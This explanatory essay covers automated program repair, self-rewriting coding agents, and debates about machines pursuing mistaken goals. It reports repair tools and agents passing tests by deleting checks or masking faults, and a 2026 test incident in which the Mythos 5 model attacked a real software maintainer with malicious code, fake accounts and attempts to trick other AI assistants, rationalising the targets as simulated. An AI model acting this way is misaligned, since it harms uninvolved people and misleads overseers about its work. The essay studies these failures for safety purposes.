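1. If the amount is greater than or equal to the balance, go to line 2. Otherwise, go to line 3.
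2. Refuse and stop.
3. Subtract the amount from the balance and pay it out.

Line 1 should use "greater than", because customers currently can't withdraw everything they have. The bank's first test, withdrawing £30 from £100, correctly leaves £70. The second, withdrawing £100 from £100, should leave nothing, but the machine rejects the withdrawal.

Only the failing test reaches line 2, so a repair program will suspect that line first. It deletes line 2, both tests pass, and it keeps the patch:

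| Withdrawal from £100 | Original code | Line 2 deleted | Line 1 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 (tested) | £70 left | £70 left | £70 left |
| £100 (tested) | refused | £0 left | £0 left |
| £500 (not tested) | refused | −£400 left | refused |

The machine will now pay out any amount to anyone. A third test that expected it to refuse £500 would have rejected this patch.

### Patching a browser under attack

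*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, a 2009 paper by Perkins, Kim and colleagues, presented ClearView. The system observed a program during normal use and recorded invariants, which are conditions that always held at particular instructions, for example that a certain number was never negative. It needed neither the program's source code nor a set of tests with expected results.

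Monitors then looked for two kinds of failure that attackers often exploit: writing outside the memory reserved for some data, and jumping to code the program should not run. The first time a monitor detected a failure, it stopped the program. If the failure recurred, ClearView checked which invariants near the point of failure no longer held. It then tried patches that forced one of them to hold again, for instance by replacing the negative number with an allowed value. It installed these patches while the program was running, observed the results, and dropped any patch that didn't prevent the failure or that made the program crash.

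ClearView used the program's own usual behaviour as its reference, so nobody had to write one down. The weakness is that an unusual but legitimate input can also break an invariant. ClearView reduced this risk by choosing invariants that held in normal runs and failed in attacks, and each patch acted only when its invariant was broken.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired a team to attack copies of the Firefox browser that ClearView was protecting. ClearView blocked all ten of the team's attacks. For seven, it also produced a patch that let Firefox keep working, and it could patch two more after engineers changed its configuration. A successful patch took about five minutes on average, according to Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software*, while Perkins and colleagues put the average time for human maintainers at 28 days. ClearView installed its patches without human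 approval, and the team tried but failed to trick it into installing a harmful one.

Surviving an attack is a lower standard than having correct code. In 2015, an MIT group that included Martin Rinard, one of ClearView's creators, re-examined the nine patches and judged at least four to be correct. ClearView also did not change the source code, so the original defect remained there until a programmer fixed it.

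### Fifty-five repairs or two?

GenProg, the best-known early system for repairing source code, repeatedly guessed at a fix and tested it. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that it gave a line a weight of 1 if only failing tests reached it, 0.1 if passing tests also reached it, and 0 if no test did. GenProg picked lines to change at random according to these weights. It then deleted each chosen line, replaced it with a line copied from elsewhere in the program, or inserted a copied line before it. It combined the patches that passed the most tests, changed them again, and stopped when one passed every test.

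"A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair" (2012) reports that the repair tool GenProg fixed 55 of 105 faults in eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code. The computing cost $403 in total, or just over $7 per repair.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 faults, none of the patches gave the right outputs even on the existing tests. Some of the test scripts had checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. They accepted any patch that produced a 0, the usual code for success, even though a program can return 0 after printing the wrong output.

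That left 18 faults with a patch that really passed the tests, and only 2 of those had a correct patch. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches for the 18 faults, 104 only removed something the program used to do, like the patch that deleted line 2 of the cash machine's code. Some created new vulnerabilities by removing security checks. The set of 105 faults was also odd, because 36 of them were places where the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, rather than bugs.

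To show how little the search was contributing, Qi and colleagues built a program called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the 105 faults and correct ones for 3, so it beat GenProg on both counts. (Sometimes the right repair is a deletion.)

When the researchers added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on those faults, it produced no patches at all. They suggest two explanations. First, the right repair was often not among the changes GenProg could make. In the cash machine, for instance, no existing line contains the comparison "greater than", so GenProg would have nothing to copy. Second, the error signal contained very little information and, unlike a thermostat's, did not show which way to go. Most of the faults had a single failing test, so a patch that was nearly right scored no better than no patch, and the search was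 close to random.

A repair program can't reject a bad patch that passes its tests, so the quality of its repairs depends partly on those tests. But it can still propose better patches. Prophet, a later system, learned the typical features of good repairs from a large collection of successful human patches, and tried the most promising candidates first. It produced correct patches for 14 of the same faults.

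### Repair without supervision

Language models are trained on a great deal of human code, so they are much better than GenProg at proposing plausible repairs. The largest public test of this was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older bug-finding tools. The organisers planted 63 security flaws in copies of real open-source software, and the systems had about 143 hours to find and repair them without human help.

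Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patched flaws were in Java programs and none in C. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, puts the real flaws at 25 and the patched ones at 12.

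A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program's normal functions. The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all seven teams had found, so a team couldn't succeed by blocking only its own example. This was a tougher standard than GenProg faced. One team's patches were correct 23% of the time and another's 100%. Before submitting a patch, the team with the perfect record fuzzed the patched program for five minutes, which means running it on a stream of generated inputs. Zhang and colleagues think that this strict filtering helped, but that the particular flaws the team patched may have helped too.

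No person approved these patches, but they went to the organisers for scoring and not into software that anyone was using.

The same researchers also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on the 63 planted flaws. They gave it an input that triggered each flaw and let it try three times. It was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. For 53 of the flaws, it produced a patch that passed every automatic check: the program built, the crash was gone and the functional tests passed. Two reviewers then read the patches and found a correct one for only 33. A simple agent designed for security repairs, using the same model, passed the checks more often but was correct slightly less often:

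| Repair program | Faults | Faults with a patch that passed the tests | Faults with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 63 | 53 | 33 |
| Security repair agent | 63 | 57 | 31 |

The two studies used different faults and tests, so the table is only a rough measure of progress. Still, about three in five of Claude Code's passing repairs were correct, compared with one in nine of GenProg's. Coding agents have become much more capable since early 2025, and a current one would very likely do better on the same flaws.

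The wrong patches resemble the deleted line in the cash machine. Where a program had an infinite loop, an agent would often add a fixed limit on the number of rounds and leave the cause in place. One patch stopped a crash by removing the instruction that released some memory, so the program leaked memory instead. Another fixed an image library's crash but gave some edge pixels the wrong colour, and no test checked those pixels.

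### Who approves the patch?

Companies that use such agents on important software have so far mostly had a person check the final result. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's agent in October 2025. By then, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, the largest with 4.5 million lines of code. In one case, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but CodeMender traced the cause to how the program tracked nested elements in an XML file.

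Besides running tests, CodeMender checks its patches by fuzzing, comparing how the old and new versions behave, and using a second language model to look for unintended changes. If that model finds one, CodeMender revises the patch. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the project's maintainers, who could still reject it.

Google opened CodeMender to its cloud customers in July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explain in *Now in preview* that the tool now confirms a suspected flaw by building a working attack and running it in an isolated environment. This saves developers from reading about flaws that don't matter. CodeMender then writes and tests a fix, which a developer has to approve before it enters the company's code. The announcement quotes satisfied customers but gives no figure for how many fixes were correct.

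Google's Chrome team also uses language models to find and fix security bugs, hundreds of them according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). One had been in the browser for more than 13 years and could have let attackers read files on a user's computer. The loop that corrects Chrome includes Google's agents and engineers, and a repair reaches users only after Google releases an update and their copy of Chrome restarts. Chrome therefore doesn't repair itself the way ClearView's copies of Firefox did.

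ClearView remains unusual among these systems because it changed running programs without anyone's approval, though only in an organised exercise. Human review is slower, and checking the patches in the Claude Code experiment took two person-weeks, while the agent's work cost about $120. But a reviewer can compare a patch with the program's purpose, including requirements that nobody thought to test.

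### Programs that rewrite themselves

GenProg repaired other programs but not its own code. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change would be an improvement. Nobody has made this practical, because such proofs are nearly always too hard to find. For example, an extra tool might help or confuse a coding agent, depending on the language model it uses.

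Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants:

1. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have it read the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and propose an improvement to itself.
3. Have it make that change to a copy of its own code.
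4. Score the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The agent can change any of its own Python code, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. It cannot change the language model's weights or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The score comes from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with tests.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first and last agents used the same models, so the gains came from the rewritten code, though the scores are low by today's standards. One agent had learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Others made several attempts at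 a task and had a model pick the best.

Choosing the highest of dozens of scores tends to exaggerate the improvement, since some agents will have been lucky. Tests on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19% for the first agent with the same model.

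The archive also mattered, because when the system kept only its latest version, one bad change held back every later version. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit one important part of its method, the human-written procedure that turned an agent's records into an instruction about what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead researcher with another group, made that procedure editable too. The new system gained about as much on Polyglot as the earlier one, but it also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots, where the earlier one struggled without special adaptation. Some agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked,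 and these additions helped again when the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

In the main experiments, the benchmark, the choice of parents and the language model were still fixed. The researchers write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how productive all its descendants are as well as by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent, also a successor, rewrites its tools during a task instead of between rounds, so it comes closer to a program that alters itself while in use.

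All of these systems improve whatever the score measures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as security, a program that rewrites itself could drift further from that goal with every generation. To limit any damage, they ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and kept a record of every change.

### Proof instead of tests

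The bank's two tests cover two withdrawals out of a practically endless number. A formal proof can cover all of them, but it needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. For the cash machine, the bank might write this:

- If the amount is no greater than the balance, the new balance is the old balance minus the amount.
- If the amount is greater than the balance, the balance stays the same.

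The version with line 1 corrected to "greater than" meets the specification for every possible amount and balance, because every withdrawal falls under one of the two rules and the program follows both. Under the first rule, it goes from line 1 to line 3 and subtracts the amount. Under the second, it goes to line 2 and stops before subtracting anything. The patch that deleted line 2 breaks the second rule, and anyone who tried to prove it correct would find this out without having to think of the £500 case.

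Qi and colleagues point out that a repair program with a specification can produce patches guaranteed to be correct. They cite AutoFix-E, which repairs programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers state what must be true before and after each routine runs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a repair program can discard any patch it can't prove correct and try another.

The proof guarantees only that the code meets the specification. Suppose a customer finds a way to enter a withdrawal of −£50 from a balance of £100. The amount is not greater than the balance, so the corrected program subtracts −£50 and the customer has £150. The proof is still correct, since the first rule requires this result and the bank forgot to specify that amounts must be positive.

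A weak specification can lead to the same bad repairs as a weak set of tests. If the bank had required only that withdrawals never push a balance below zero, a patch that refused every withdrawal could be proved to meet the specification. Ariane 5's software shut itself down as its specification required, so a proof that it met that part of its specification would not have saved the rocket.

A proof is a much better check than a handful of tests when someone can write down what the code should do. This is realistic for a cash machine or a sorting routine. It is much harder for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because no one knows how to prove from the code that it will solve more programming problems when a particular language model uses it.

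### Did anyone tell it to do that?

Suppose a better repair program corrects line 1 of the cash machine's program. Nobody foresaw the fault, or the bank would have fixed it, and nobody wrote the repair. The patched program contains a comparison that was not in the original, which meets the condition DeMarco set in 2003. ClearView's patches and the tools that coding agents have written for themselves also meet it.

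Samuel would have answered, correctly, that people supplied the procedure that found the repair. The execution claim holds for the repair program too. But its programmer told it to find a change that makes the tests pass, and did not tell it to change line 1. With only the bank's two tests, deleting line 2 satisfies that instruction as well as correcting line 1 does, even though the deletion makes the bank lose money.

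## Would a self-correcting program correct a mistaken goal?

In 1960 Wiener worried that a machine controlling nuclear weapons might do what the bank's repair program did, and meet its stated goal while causing ruinous harm. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to launch those weapons. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough of them. It would have to practise on war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

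Wiener also gave a peacetime example. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The factory's program might be very good at correcting errors. If a machine jams, the program can measure the drop in output and speed up another machine. But its reference is the number of bottles, so unsold bottles produce no error signal.

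If someone who wants a room at 19 degrees types 29 into the thermostat, the feedback loop will bring the room to 29 degrees. The room is then 10 degrees warmer than the person wants, but no part of the loop measures that error. A better controller would only reach 29 degrees sooner. Training likewise reduces a model's loss whether or not the developers chose the right loss.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, factory machinery kills his son, and the company sends him £200 as consolation. Wiener expected similar trouble wherever two very different agents work together and one has an incomplete account of the purpose. If people can't stop a machine in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

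### Would an intelligent machine notice?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would detect such a mistake by itself. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises a family of scenarios in which a superintelligent AI carries out a well-meant goal disastrously. In one, an AI with the goal of making people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. His argument goes roughly like this:

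1. A superintelligent machine knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities may be off, and it often has to cut a search short.
2. Its makers tell it that the drip plan is not what they meant and comes from a design error.
3. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond doubt, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
4. A machine with such a contradiction at its core would have made similar blunders all along, and could hardly have become superintelligent.

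In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore predicts instead that the machine will detect the contradiction while engineers are still developing it. It will then recommend a new design, in which many weak constraints jointly determine what it does. It will recommend this because the old design is unstable, not out of respect for human values. But as a side effect, the code that checks its plans against its designers' intentions will always have final control over the machine's actions.

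Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) had already attacked a similar idea in *Ghosts in the Machine*, which retells stories about beginners learning to program. One student's program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, so the answer was always zero. The student thought that the right order was obvious and that the computer should rearrange the lines. According to Yudkowsky, people imagine a ghost inside the machine that reads the instructions and decides how to follow them. He argues that there is no such ghost: "The program is the AI." Even a machine's rejection of an instruction as mistaken has to follow from its code and data.

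A commenter pointed out that the student's expectation was reasonable, because in some programming languages the computer does work out the order of the calculations. This is true, but only because somebody designed those languages to work that way.

People on Yudkowsky's side of the argument have a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A very intelligent machine might work out what its makers meant better than they could explain it, but this would affect its choices only if its way of choosing took account of what they meant. The makers also can't simply tell the machine to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to understand them. Someone has to code that instruction while the machine still understands very little, and any mistake in the code will determine what values it later adopts.

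### Where the two arguments are weak

One of Loosemore's readers asked him why a machine programmed to maximise a formula called B001 would switch to B002, even if its makers would prefer B002. Loosemore answered that by "benevolence" he meant the ordinary human idea, not the formula, and that his essay was about the gap between them, but his answer doesn't give the machine a reason to switch.

The bottle factory shows where his argument goes wrong. Its program can be mistaken about how many bottles a plan will produce, and a clever program would allow for this and check its estimates. But the owner's protest that nobody is buying the bottles isn't evidence about how many the plan will produce, so the program can treat its own reasoning as fallible and carry on without contradiction. Step 3 works only if the machine's goal is already to do what its makers meant, because then their protest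 is excellent evidence that the plan will fail.

Loosemore's argument about checks is stronger, because a program needs only another piece of code to compare its plans with what its makers say they want. He notes that Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea in 2011, but then objected that a machine with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would rewire the programmers before asking them about it. The scenario fails if asking first outranks every other goal.

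He is right that this depends on the order of priorities, and that the check in Yudkowsky's example is badly written. But a rule to ask first, like Schneider's ban on sending messages, has to cover every way around it, including subtler ones such as getting a yes by describing the plan flatteringly. Yudkowsky is still right about the more general point that a check is more code and can contain mistakes too.

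The weakness in Yudkowsky's argument is its assumption that people write the goal before the machine gains understanding. Developers make language models in the opposite order. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have to pick up concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Developers can then train a model to act on these concepts without defining them in code. The essay grants that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, so whether a particular model acts on what it understands has to be tested.

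### A second reference

The factory owner could add a second reference, such as the number of bottles on order, but that number could be a poor guide too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed treating the goal as something the machine has to estimate. His three principles, published in Scientific American, are that the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that it learns about them from the choices people make.

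Such a machine has a reason to accept correction. Suppose that it has thought of an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The owner knows which it is, but the machine doesn't. It has three options:

- Act at once. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and letting the owner either approve it or switch the machine off. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

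Deferring to the owner is best because the owner will stop the action only when it is bad. The machine also needs no separate rule against disabling its off switch, because disabling the switch and acting would reduce the expected value from 6 to −2 by the machine's own standard.

More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) and deferring to an owner who is always right is worth 10p. Deferring is therefore better by 20(1 − p), the expected harm that the owner would prevent.

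One objection is that people make mistakes. Suppose that the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to an owner who is always right | Defer to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

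At 60%, deferring to the fallible owner is by far the best choice. At 95%, acting alone is slightly better, and at 99% clearly better, because the owner then does more harm by stopping good actions than good by stopping bad ones.

The machine may also stop being uncertain about what humans value. Russell replies that it may never become completely certain, but the advantage of deferring becomes small long before that. If the delay from asking the owner reduces the payoff by 0.5, a machine that is more than 97.5% sure of the action will do better without asking, even if the owner is always right.

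If a machine is right about what its owner wants 99% of the time, he may be glad not to be asked. The danger is a machine that is 99% sure and wrong. Suppose that a household robot sees its owner press the snooze button every morning and infers that he wants to be late for work. It becomes surer with each morning it watches. When he finally tells it to wake him on time, it may dismiss the request as one of his occasional mistakes. The error is in the robot's method of working out his goal from his behaviour, which is fixed even though the goal is not.

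### A test that reached a real person

Nobody has built a superintelligent machine with a wrong formula for happiness. But there is now some evidence about how trained models behave when the way to finish a task conflicts with what people want, and much of the best evidence comes from an accident.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, which required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

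In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach the data by sabotaging real software that a stranger maintained. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI assistants into helping. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was attacking as invented characters in the test.

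Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this false belief explained the attack. When a task gets too long for a model's context, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with another program faking the internet's responses, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

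After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, the additions made no difference to how often it attacked, and with all 16 it attacked in every run they observed. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is a problem for Loosemore's view, because the model could evidently judge that its plan was harmful, yet that ability didn't stop it from attacking. It is also an imperfect example of a genie that knows and doesn't care. The answers and the attacks came from separate runs that started at the same point, so a model that gave the right answer when asked may never have considered the question while attacking. Among the models that attacked, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 11% to 57%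 of attacks, depending on the model.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant among the maintainer's files and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task. They suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they had no access to its details and describe their evidence as indirect.

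If the goal was biasing the model's beliefs, that would be a serious problem for any scheme that relies on a machine to notice from the evidence that its goal is mistaken. An earlier investigation by Anthropic into similar incidents found the same bias, along with a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed.

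The instruction not to attack cut attacks from every observed run to about one in eight. Facts about the maintainer had no such effect. So the model responded much more to a rule than to information from which it could have worked out the rule.

### Do newer models behave better?

Other models attacked much less often in some of the replays. In Anthropic's replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the task, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their replay frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and actions was clear in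 just three, all Anthropic's.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a security challenge and a tempting target outside it. This is how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason they gave when they didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
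| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, while the attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.5 mostly gave up when an attack seemed impractical, and it might well attack if attacking were easier.

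Newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse otherwise, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed them. Its attacks still broke the limits of the task.

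### Models that work out what people mean

These were difficult security challenges, and a model that had repeatedly failed at one was more likely than usual to try something else. In everyday use, language models are often good at working out what people want. *Ghosts in the Machine* describes a beginner whose program for oatmeal cookies began with an instruction to preheat the oven, and another who added comments such as "Now I need you to put these letters on the screen" to tell the computer what to do. In 2008 this was a joke about people who didn't understand computers, but today someone can type the same sentence into a chatbot and get a working program.

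Evidence from a great many ordinary tasks suggests that models now carry out what people intend as well as understanding it. There is also some evidence from a less ordinary task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four leading models the job of coding assistant in an AI lab and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. Some people conclude from this kind of evidence that the old warnings were wrong, but a model can follow its users' intentions nearly all the time and still abandon them when a task gets hard, as Mythos 5 did.

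Developers are trying to make this ability more dependable. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, so an instruction is evidence about the goal, much as people's choices are in Russell's proposal. The Spec also sets limits that no user can change.

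Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may consider that the person once said they wanted predictable hours, but it should state this assumption so that the person can correct it. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that models should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, under the new version. He welcomes this, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

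The Spec is also a reference, and OpenAI measures how far models depart from it by having another language model read the Spec and grade their answers against it. If the Spec contains a mistake, a model can get full marks for following the mistake. OpenAI does check the more detailed rubrics it uses for scoring. People label sample answers as acceptable or not, and when a rubric's score conflicts with a label, a reviewer works out whether the fault lies in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the label. The reviewer can go back to the question and think about it, whereas on a 737 MAX, a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong.

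OpenAI does not want its models to correct the Model Spec themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. Models should follow a chain of command of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI reasonably worries that if it trained models to disobey whenever they judged that society would benefit, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Under this approach, a model working as intended may carry out a mistaken goal if the mistake comes from high enough up the chain.

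OpenAI's latest Spec adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company's current models do not yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI revises the document using research, experience and public comments, and it replaced the previous version after ten weeks. Wiener's factory owner could also have changed the program's goal at any time, but found out six months too late that it needed changing.
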